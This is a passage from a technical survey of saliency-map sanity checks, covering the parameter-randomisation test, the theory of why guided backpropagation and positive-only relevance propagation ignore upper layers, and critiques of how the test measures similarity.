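Two papers from 2026 repeated the parameter-randomisation test on other networks. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) used MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for devices with limited computing power. It identified 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves with about 99.4 per cent accuracy. Saini and Manikandan randomised its parameters from the top layer down and compared heat maps by rank correlation, using 40 photographs from the four apple classes.

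| Layers randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| And the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| And blocks 14 to 17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| And blocks 10 to 13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| And blocks 6 to 9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Randomising the classifier on top makes the network's answers meaningless, yet the SmoothGrad maps still ranked the pixels in much the same order as before. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails. The correlation dropped sharply only when the randomisation reached blocks 14 to 17. SmoothGrad's maps therefore do depend on learned weights, but much more on those in the feature blocks further down than on those in the classifier, which turns image features into a diagnosis. Grad-CAM's maps changed more when the classifier was randomised, but their correlation of 0.392 was still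 well above zero.

The photographs may account for part of these correlations. Leaves in this collection appear in a consistent position against a uniform background, so any two maps that score the leaf higher than the background will agree to some extent, even if they come from unrelated networks. The sample is also small and contains only apple leaves, so the exact figures may not hold for the other crops.

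The failure changes how to read another result in the same paper. Saini and Manikandan made rough masks of the diseased tissue by picking out leaf pixels with unusual colours, then checked whether each map's highest point fell inside the mask. It did on 61.6 per cent of the images for SmoothGrad and 32.0 per cent for Grad-CAM, compared with about 15.6 per cent expected by chance. As Saini and Manikandan themselves warn, diseased spots differ sharply from the surrounding leaf in colour and texture, so a method that responds mainly to the image would find them too. SmoothGrad's higher score therefore does not by itself show that it is the better guide to what the network uses.

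### A rerun on three ImageNet networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) covers more methods and images. It compares maps from a trained network with maps from a randomised copy for 565 ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the rank correlation, ignoring signs, for some of the methods with all convolutional and linear layers randomised. A dash means the comparison did not include the method on that network.

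| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| Relevance propagation, ε rule | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ rule | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | −0.502 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | constant map | 0.131 |
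| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.120 |

The gradient and Grad-CAM again do well on this test, and Integrated Gradients again keeps some of its original pattern on every network. The ε rule of relevance propagation is closely related to gradient times input, so its correlations of 0.165 to 0.341 also fit the earlier results. The comparison leaves out guided backpropagation, the best-known failure, so it provides no new evidence about that method.

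SmoothGrad's correlation is 0.010 on the transformer, 0.084 on VGG-16 and 0.233 on ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure is close to the 0.256 that Saini and Manikandan found after randomising their whole network. Their figure of 0.746 came from a different stage of the test, in which only the classifier was randomised. A report that a method "passed" means little unless it names the network and the randomised layers.

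The "full" randomisation in *Playing the Network Backward* leaves some trained parts unchanged. It keeps the normalisation layers in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, whereas Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the normalisation settings of Inception v3. In the transformer, it also keeps the position information, the initial class token and the weights that produce the queries, keys and values from which attention is computed. The αβ rule, which passes positive and negative contributions back separately and weights them differently, has the highest correlation in the table, 0.454 on ViT-B/16. Some of that similarity could come from the trained parts that remained. However, the other methods were tested on the same partly randomised transformer, and the gradient's correlation there was practically zero.

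For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the maps from the trained and randomised versions of ResNet-50 have a correlation of −0.502. The map clearly changed, but the randomised network tends to give low scores where the trained one gave high scores. Unrelated maps would have a correlation near zero, so the randomised map may still follow the layout of the photograph, with high and low scores reversed.

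Whether KernelSHAP passes this test depends on the similarity measure. The method divides a photograph into patches that follow visible boundaries, runs the network with different patches hidden, and estimates each patch's contribution from the outputs. On VGG-16, the rank correlation between the trained and random maps was only 0.075, which is a pass, but the edge-orientation similarity was 0.868, which is a bad failure. The measures disagree because the patch borders come from the photograph and stay the same whichever network is explained, while the scores inside them change. Rank correlation is more relevant here, since KernelSHAP's explanation consists of the patch scores and not the borders. But a viewer may be impressed by how neatly the patches fit the object, even though the network has no effect on that fit.

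Attention rollout has a correlation of only 0.120, although it produces the same map for every class. The random layers change the contents of the tokens, which changes the attention weights. A method's map can therefore change clearly when the learned weights are lost and still contain no information about why the network preferred one class to another.

*Playing the Network Backward* also examines how each map is calculated. It treats a backward pass as a set of random paths from the logit through the network to the pixels, and measures the difference between two sets with the Hellinger distance. This distance is 0 if both networks give every path the same probability and 1 if they have no path in common. As the randomisation went deeper, the distance from the trained network rose to about the level between two independently randomised copies (0.94 to 1.00). Yet the heat maps for the αβ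 rule still resembled each other, particularly on the transformer. The weights strongly affected the paths, but much of that effect disappeared when the method added up all the paths ending at each pixel. The paper accepts that such a map is still unsuitable for debugging, since the user sees only the final scores.

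## Why do some methods redraw the image?

If a network with random weights produces a heat map with a recognisable bird in it, the bird must come from the photograph. How it gets into the map depends on the method. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the photograph's pixel values. Any gradient taken through ReLUs depends on which ReLUs are active, and that pattern changes at edges in the image. Guided backpropagation averages filters, which rebuilds the picture patch by patch. Some relevance propagation rules discard almost all the information from the upper layers, so the lower layers almost entirely determine the map.

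### Multiplying by the input

The invented row of six pixels below crosses a white stroke on a black background. Gradient times input is always zero for the black pixels. The two gradients are unrelated, as they might be for a trained network and a randomised one.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, network A | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
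| Gradient, network B | −0.5 | 1.4 | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Map, network A | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Map, network B | 0 | 0 | −1.08 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each gradient has its largest value on the background, at pixel 5 for network A and pixel 2 for network B. The multiplication removes both values, and the two maps mark the same two pixels with opposite signs.

The effect doesn't require a black background. Suppose the gradient at each pixel is a random number $u_i$ with mean zero and the same spread everywhere. The average size of the score is then

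$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i u_i| = |x_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|u_i|$$

which is the photograph times a constant. The signed score averages zero. This accounts for the mixed result in the parameter-randomisation test, where the signed rank correlation fell to about zero while the bird stayed visible.

To test the effect of multiplying by the input without a network, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same input by each of two random vectors. They concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when most pixels are zero. They also point out that for a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while Integrated Gradients returns a noisy version of the input image. Several other methods, including DeepLIFT and one rule of relevance propagation, approximate the product of the input and the gradient in ReLU networks, so they have the same problem.

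Giving a zero pixel a score of zero is defensible, because setting that pixel to zero changes nothing. But which shade counts as zero depends on how the developer chose to preprocess the image. If the developer rescales pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, and adjusts the first layer so that the network computes the same function, the blank areas of the map move from the black parts of the photograph to the middle greys.

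### Edges from the pattern of active ReLUs

The plain gradient has no factor $x_i$, and for a linear model it doesn't depend on the photograph at all. In a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, the photograph affects the gradient only by determining which ReLUs are active. Adebayo and colleagues show that this effect is enough to produce edges in the gradient. Their network slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results.

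The derivation is easier in one dimension. With filter weights $w_{-1}, w_0, w_1$, the value entering the ReLU at position $j$ and the network's output are

$$z_j = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} w_k\, x_{j+k}, \qquad \ell(x) = \sum_j \text{ReLU}(z_j)$$

Pixel $i$ enters $z_{i-k}$ with weight $w_k$. Let $a_j$ be 1 if $z_j > 0$ and 0 otherwise, which is the slope of the ReLU at position $j$. The chain rule then gives

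$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} a_{i-k}\, w_k$$

For example, the filter (−1, 0, 1) computes $z_j = x_{j+1} - x_{j-1}$. Without padding, it fits at positions 2 to 5 of a six-value input that steps from 0 to 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output $z$ | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Active, $a$ | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
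| Gradient | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel 4 enters $z_3$ with weight +1 and $z_5$ with weight −1. Of these two positions, only 3 has an active ReLU, so the gradient at pixel 4 is +1. Pixel 3 enters $z_2$ with weight +1 and $z_4$ with weight −1. Of these two, only position 4 is active, so the gradient at pixel 3 is −1. The map marks only the four pixels around the step, although the network is untrained and has no classes.

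In two dimensions, the sum runs over the nine positions around a pixel, so the pattern of active ReLUs there determines the gradient. Across a uniform region the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. It equals the sum of the filter's weights if all the ReLUs are active and zero if none are. The gradient changes where the pattern changes, which is at an edge.

If the step in the example goes from 1 down to 0, the filter outputs are 0, −1, −1 and 0, no ReLU is active, and the map is blank. A single filter therefore marks edges in only one direction. The result also depends on the slope of the ReLU at exactly zero. The table uses a slope of 0, as common software does. Adebayo and colleagues define it as 1, which would make all four ReLUs active and give a gradient of −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, marking the ends of the row and missing the step. In a real photograph, neighbouring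 pixels are rarely identical, so tiny differences would determine which ReLUs are active in a nearly flat region, and this filter would produce speckle there.

This small network also shows why such a map can look the same for every class. If the logit for class $c$ were $v_c\,\ell(x)$, the gradient map for every class would be the same pattern times $v_c$, and software that rescales the map would remove that difference. With many filters, classes can weight the edges differently, but the edges stay in the same places as in the photograph.

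Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle "perhaps" applies to stacked layers. Gradient maps from deep networks usually look speckled, and few look like outlines. One reason they differ from the toy network's map is that the toy network gives every position the same weight in the final sum. If each position has its own positive or negative weight, neighbouring contributions cancel and the outline is lost in noise.

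### How guided backpropagation recovers the picture

Guided backpropagation prevents that cancellation. Nie and colleagues proved this for a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a final layer with a separate weight $V$ for every filter, position and class. All the weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Let $y$ be one patch of the image, written as a list of numbers, and $w_i$ the $i$-th filter. The patch contributes one of these sums to the map:

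$$\text{Gradient:}\;\sum_i V_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]\,w_i \qquad \text{DeconvNet:}\;\sum_i \max(V_i,0)\,w_i$$

$$\text{Guided backpropagation:}\;\sum_i \max(V_i,0)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]\,w_i$$

In this example, the patch has two pixels, $y = (2, 1)$, and there are eight filters of length one. Four are active on this patch and appear in the table. The other four point in the opposite directions, so their responses are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. The upper weights are invented, and those for "dog" are the reverse of those for "cat".

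| Active filter | Response to the patch | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The unweighted sum of the four active filters is (2.4, 1.2), which is 1.2 times the patch. The sum looks like the patch even though no single filter does, because a filter is active only if it points in roughly the same direction as the patch.

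The gradient adds the filters with their signed weights, which gives (−0.4, 0.8) for "cat" and (0.4, −0.8) for "dog". Both are at right angles to the patch, and they are exact opposites, as they should be for classes with opposite weights. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, which gives (1, 1) for "cat" and (1.4, 0.2) for "dog". Both of these maps resemble the patch, even though the classes have opposite weights. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the patch, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

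With many Gaussian filters, the resemblance becomes exact on average. Split a filter into a part along the patch and a part across it. Whether the filter is active depends only on the part along the patch. The part across it is as likely to point one way as the other, so it averages to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V, 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

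The average contribution of each filter is the product of these two terms, which points along the patch and does not depend on the class. Putting all the overlapping patches back in their places gives the theorem of Nie and colleagues. If $N$ is large enough, the guided backpropagation map of any logit $k$ is approximately the input image, up to scale:

$$E_{\text{guided}}^{\,k}(x) \approx x$$

The proof ignores the border of the image and assumes that all patches have the same length $\lVert y\rVert$. Real patches vary in length, and the formula divides each patch by its length. A dim patch therefore appears as strong as a bright one, which alters the contrast of the recovered image.

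A companion theorem shows that the gradient and DeconvNet maps in this network are approximately Gaussian noise. The gradient uses only active filters, but its upper weights average zero. DeconvNet uses only positive upper weights, but it includes inactive filters, and the average over all filters is zero. Only guided backpropagation applies both restrictions, so its terms don't cancel. The gradient map retains a trace of the image in the correlations between its pixels, but for an image of ordinary size the noise hides it.

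The number of filters needed for a good recovery grows with the size of the filter. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters of 3 × 3 × 3 numbers are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every pixel value, so each filter covers the whole image and the required number is enormous.

Their experiments support this explanation. In a convolutional network with random weights and 256 filters of size 7 × 7 × 3, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clear picture therefore depends on both small filters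 and the altered ReLU rule.

### Why DeconvNet needs max-pooling

The theorem applies to a simple random network without max-pooling. Most of the networks people explain have max-pooling, so DeconvNet's maps can be recognisable in practice without contradicting the theorem.

At a pooling layer, DeconvNet sends its signal back only to the position of the maximum. Inactive units output zero, so in a window with outputs 0, 0, 0.4 and 1.3, the signal goes back to the active unit that output 1.3. Pooling therefore mostly limits the signal to active units, a restriction that DeconvNet otherwise lacks. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The other two methods behaved as before.

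The substitute is imperfect because the unit with output 0.4 gets no signal, even though it is active too. And if all four outputs are zero, the software must still send the signal to one of them. Adding filters can make guided backpropagation's error arbitrarily small, but it can't remove these mistakes. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mistakes cause the odd texture often visible in DeconvNet maps.

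### Deeper and trained networks

Nie and colleagues argue that the one-layer result also holds for deeper random networks, because the signal passed back to the first layer still behaves like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. This argument treats each weight as independent of the rest of the signal, which is a reasonable approximation in wide layers. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced fine details of the photograph, while the gradient map was noise.

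The assumption of random filters no longer holds after training. Learned filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so none is active on a flat patch of sky, and the patch disappears from the map. Later layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. Guided backpropagation removes some of the background, while a simple edge detector keeps every edge in it.

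One possible explanation for why the class still makes no difference involves VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Guided backpropagation combines the maps for this layer's neurons using only positive weights. If those maps are nearly identical, any positively weighted average of them is nearly the same map, whatever the class.

Their evidence for the assumption is that two randomly chosen neurons have very similar histograms of incoming weights. This is weak evidence, because two neurons can have the same weights attached to quite different features. The argument works only if each neuron's positive weights are spread over so many features that the differences average out. Random weights are spread this way by construction, but the histograms don't show that trained weights are.

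Networks with a mixture of trained and random layers provide better evidence. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up and left the rest random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map lost more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, the map barely changed when they also loaded the fully connected layers, which turn image features into a choice between classes.

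They then loaded all the trained weights except those of one layer, which they left random. A random first layer made the map blurry, a random middle layer left it clean but with much of the background, and a random layer near the top of the convolutional stack had little visible effect. So guided backpropagation does depend on learned weights, mostly those in the layers nearest the input image.

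That failure is weaker than the one Adebayo and colleagues reported, and a programming error may explain part of the difference. Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the earlier code that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomised. The main finding does not depend on the bug, because in Sixt and colleagues' own tests the guided backpropagation map stayed the same after they randomised VGG-16's last layer.

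### How relevance propagation loses the upper layers

Relevance propagation fails in a different way under the $z^+$ rule, which passes back only positive contributions. Excitation backpropagation uses this rule too. Let $h_i$ be the output of lower unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to upper unit $j$. The rule divides the relevance $r_j$ of each upper unit among the lower units in proportion to their positive contributions:

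$$r_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad Z_{ij} = \frac{\max(w_{ij}h_i,\,0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{kj}h_k,\,0)}$$

Column $j$ of the matrix $Z$ lists the shares of relevance that upper unit $j$ passes to the lower units. No share is negative, and each column adds up to one. The heat map is the product of these matrices, one per layer, applied to the relevance at the output.

Consider a network with two units in every layer and the same matrix each time:

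$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The "cat" explanation starts with all its relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and the "dog" explanation starts with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | "Cat" map | "Dog" map | Difference per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
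| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two classes' maps to 0.3 of its previous size, because $Z$ turns (1, −1) into (0.3, −0.3). After 16 layers, the number of weight layers in VGG-16, the difference would be about four billionths of its original size, even though the two classes started with no relevance in common. The maps converge because no share is negative, so each layer can only average its columns, which brings them closer together.

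Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and suppose that no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are at right angles. Then the product converges to a matrix of rank one, which means that it has the form

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^\top$$

for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ from above gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$. The upper layers and the choice of class affect only the number $\gamma^\top v$, which scales the map $c$ or flips its sign. Scaling disappears when software normalises the map for display.

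The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the running product. Each new column is a combination of the old ones with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone they span, and the largest angle cannot grow. If the angle stopped shrinking before reaching zero, the later matrices would have to be of the kinds the theorem excludes.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show how close their heat maps come to this limit. The theorem also excludes convolutions with a 1 by 1 filter, which send relevance only to the same position in the layer below, so columns for different positions are at right angles. Relevance then converges separately at each position, and the upper layers can still determine which positions are bright. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

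### Measuring the convergence

To measure the convergence in practice, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at an upper layer with random vectors. They sent two of these vectors back through the same network on the same image and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each layer below. A similarity of 1 means that the direction of the signal no longer depends on what the upper layers send back. They used five random vectors per image.

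The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for every modified backward pass tested except DeepLIFT and the relevance rule that amounts to gradient times input. The $z^+$ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even on the small six-layer network. In convolutional layers, the similarity was measured separately at each position, so a value near 1 means that the features at that position have converged, but the relative brightness of different positions may still vary.

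Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also converged in this measurement, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. They set negative signals to zero during the backward pass, so it is not a plain product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues regard this as a separate failure and say their results agree with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. They reject an earlier explanation by Gu and colleagues, that relevance propagation is insensitive to the class because information about active ReLUs and pooling positions is missing.

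### Why DeepLIFT does not converge

DeepLIFT handles positive and negative contributions separately, but it passes both kinds back and allows them to mix. A negative relevance of −0.4 that goes back through a weight of −0.5 becomes a positive relevance of 0.2. Leaving out the mask that selects units by the sign of their change from the reference image, the rule for positive relevance in a linear layer is

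$$r^{+}_{\text{lower}} = W_{+}^\top\, r^{+}_{\text{upper}} + W_{-}^\top\, r^{-}_{\text{upper}}$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain the positive and negative weights. Sixt and colleagues tested whether the mixing is what matters by removing it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. This altered DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the $z^+$ rule. The experiment is good evidence for their explanation, because it changes one part of a method that works and reproduces the failure.

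Negative entries don't by themselves prevent convergence. If the off-diagonal entries of the example matrix become −0.4 and −0.3, the "cat" map after five layers is (0.5725, −0.4275) and the "dog" map is (−0.5700, 0.4300). The absolute values of the two maps are as similar as before. By contrast, a matrix with columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) rotates every vector by the same angle, so two maps that start at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers.

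Relevance propagation has settings that include negative contributions. The $\alpha\beta$ rule replaces $Z$ with $\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-$, where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ hold the shares of the positive and negative contributions, and $\alpha - \beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it is the $z^+$ rule. Sixt and colleagues found that whether it converges depends on the setting and the network:

| Setting | What happens to the signal from the upper layers |
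|---|---|
| $z$ rule, equal to gradient times input in simple ReLU networks | Does not converge |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Converges, among the fastest |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Converges |
| $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | Converges less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50; the maps are noisy |
| $z$ rule in fully connected layers, $\alpha\beta$ rule in convolutional layers | Does not converge in the fully connected layers, then converges in the convolutional ones |

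The mixed setting in the last row is a common recommendation. On VGG-16, its maps do change when the weights are randomised, but Sixt and colleagues observe that the change is mostly in the brightness of each area, while the details inside the area stay the same. The change in brightness could be enough to tell a cat from a dog on the other side of the picture, but not to show which details of the cat mattered. On ResNet-50, even this coarse change is limited, because the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, which a few 3 by 3 filters can mix completely.

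Singular values can describe the loss by degrees. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, and a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) decomposes explanations into singular values and shows that if all but the first vanish, the maps for two outputs are rescaled copies of each other. In the two-unit example, the values are 1.01 and 0.30 after one layer, and 1.01 and 0.0024 after five. The same paper postulates a "sweet spot" at which a method keeps enough of the smaller values to separate classes and still gives stable maps. The noisy maps at $\alpha = 5$ are consistent with a conflict between separating classes and keeping maps stable.

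### A single explanation for both failures

Guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule produce similar pictures, but the two theories explain them separately. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a common cause. They argue that both methods increase alignment at every layer, where alignment is the cosine similarity between a heat map and the input image.

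They group the methods under what they call a negative filtering rule. Such a rule deletes some terms from the gradient's backward pass, and the signal that remains has a larger inner product with the activations of the layer below. For guided backpropagation this is easy to verify. The inner product of the gradient signal with those activations is

$$\sum_{j\ \text{active}} z_j\, r_j$$

where $z_j$ is the value that entered ReLU $j$ and $r_j$ the signal coming back to it. Every $z_j$ in the sum is positive, so deleting the terms with negative $r_j$ can only make it larger. In the example with the patch (2, 1), the sum for "cat" is 2 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the gradient and 2 + 1 = 3 for guided backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues prove that the $z^+$ rule also belongs to this group, as does RectGrad, a method that keeps only the signals contributing most at each ReLU.

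Zheng and colleagues' first theorem extends the result of Nie and colleagues. It shows that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any negative filtering rule approximately returns the input if the weights are isotropic, meaning that their distribution is the same in every direction. Zheng and colleagues present this as a milder assumption than Gaussian weights, but it is milder only if it applies to each filter as a whole. If the entries of a filter must also be independent, as the theorem's wording suggests, a result associated with Maxwell implies that the filter must be Gaussian.

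Zheng and colleagues tested the assumption on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. Weights drawn uniformly from a ring, which are isotropic but not Gaussian, aligned with the image about as well as Gaussian ones. Weights with each entry drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are not isotropic, aligned much worse and distorted the colours. They count the ring result against the older theory, which they say predicts that Gaussian weights do best. But Nie and colleagues proved only that Gaussian weights are sufficient for recovery, so the ring experiment extends their result rather than contradicting it.

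The averaging argument for one layer can't simply be repeated in a deeper network, because once an upper layer has filtered its signal, that signal is no longer independent of the activations below. Zheng and colleagues' second theorem, their more substantial addition, addresses this for a layer whose filters all have the same length and are at right angles to each other. It shows that a signal proportional to the layer's activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a signal whose entries are independent random numbers from the same distribution.

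Two of the filters from the patch example, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have activations of 2 and 1 on the patch (2, 1). Adding the filters weighted by these activations gives back the patch, whereas equal weights give (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the patch. An upper layer that brings the signal closer to the activations therefore helps the layer below it recover the image. On this account, randomising the upper layers barely changes the map because random weights produce alignment just as well as learned ones.

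To test this, Zheng and colleagues used the ordinary gradient in the lower layers of VGG-16 and a filtering rule in the upper ones, then moved the boundary between them down. The more layers used the filtering rule, the closer the map came to the input. This happened with both random and trained weights, although the trained network's maps were less well aligned. The theorem's conditions hold roughly for the random network but not for the trained one, whose filters are more alike and differ more in length. The theory's support for trained networks, which are the ones users want explained, therefore comes more from measurements than from proof.

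Zheng and colleagues also dispute part of the rank-one explanation. They argue that it predicts the same map after any change to the upper layers, whereas their own explanation predicts a different map whenever the alignment breaks. They set most of the weights to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the input neurons in a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. This shows that the methods can respond to the upper layers, and that a test using random weights may miss that response.

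This doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues, though, because deleting nearly all the weights in a layer produces the zero columns and non-overlapping columns that their theorem excludes. Another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments fits the rank-one explanation well. They started the backward pass from the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations, then from the smallest 10 per cent of the nonzero ones. The maps differed when the starting layer was near the image, but the difference shrank as they moved the starting layer further from the image, until the maps were the same.

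The two sides also disagree about what the maps are for. Sixt and colleagues say a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain a prediction. Zheng and colleagues interpret the map as showing what information from the image the network uses, not how important each pixel is. To support this, they fed guided backpropagation maps into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as if they were photographs. When the evidence for the predicted class changed little, the original prediction was more likely to be correct.

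It is too strong to say that the network "uses" what the map shows. In a random network, the map contains almost the whole photograph, although the network makes no meaningful decision with it. In a trained network, the map shows which parts of the picture get through the lower layers and is nearly the same for every class. The feedback experiment shows that the map preserves enough of the picture for the network to recognise many of the objects. The output of an edge detector might also preserve enough, and comparing the two would show whether the map adds anything.

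## Are the randomisation tests themselves reliable?

Much of the case against guided backpropagation rests on the parameter-randomisation test, in which its maps barely changed after researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Critics of the test have questioned how it handles negative scores, which pictures it uses, how it measures similarity, and what randomising the upper layers does to a network. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but argue that two maps can look alike or different for reasons unrelated to whether the method is faithful.

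### Missing signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised the first objection in *A Note about* (2018). They were replying to an early workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had found that Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 as the network's weights became random.

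Sundararajan and Taly trace this result to two choices. The workshop paper ranked the absolute values of the scores, and it included pixels that score zero whatever the network computes. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. These pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which raises the correlation even if all the other scores are unrelated. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and tied pixels get their average rank, the expected correlation is about

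$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. It agrees with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, in which two random positive vectors had a correlation above 0.8 when half their entries were shared zeros.

Keeping the signs places the zeros between the negative and positive scores, where they no longer raise the correlation. Over 50 MNIST images, the average signed correlation between the trained and randomised networks dropped to 0.

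Sundararajan and Taly also computed the rank correlation of absolute scores for the non-black pixels alone. It fell sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4. To explain this, they multiplied pairs of random vectors by the same image and got an average correlation of 0.424. A bright pixel tends to get a large score in both products. Two maps that share only the image can therefore correlate this strongly, so zero is the wrong reference point for a method that multiplies by the input.

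The usual display also hides some of the change. When Sundararajan and Taly coloured positive and negative scores differently, the scores on parts of a handwritten 8 switched sign as the weights became random. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero, because it equals the change in the label's logit from the baseline, and the randomised network gave the original label a much lower logit. Software that stretches every map to full brightness hides this fall.

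Adebayo and colleagues responded to this criticism in their better-known paper by also reporting signed correlations, and Integrated Gradients passes on those. The original warning still applies to the unsigned picture. Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and they say they haven't shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. Their point about zeros doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the input.

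### Removing the multiplication, and trying text

To measure the effect of the multiplication, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised an Inception network from the top down and computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $(x - \bar{x})$. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. They recommend that users compare both versions to see how much of a map's structure comes from the input.

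That is a useful check, but the shorter version measures the model's average sensitivity to a pixel instead of how much the pixel contributed to the output.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on text, using a BERT language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The researchers added up the scores over that list to get one score per token, and many positive and negative scores cancelled out. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity to the original explanation was close to zero, with or without the multiplication. They conclude that these explanations are more sensitive to a model's weights for text than for images.

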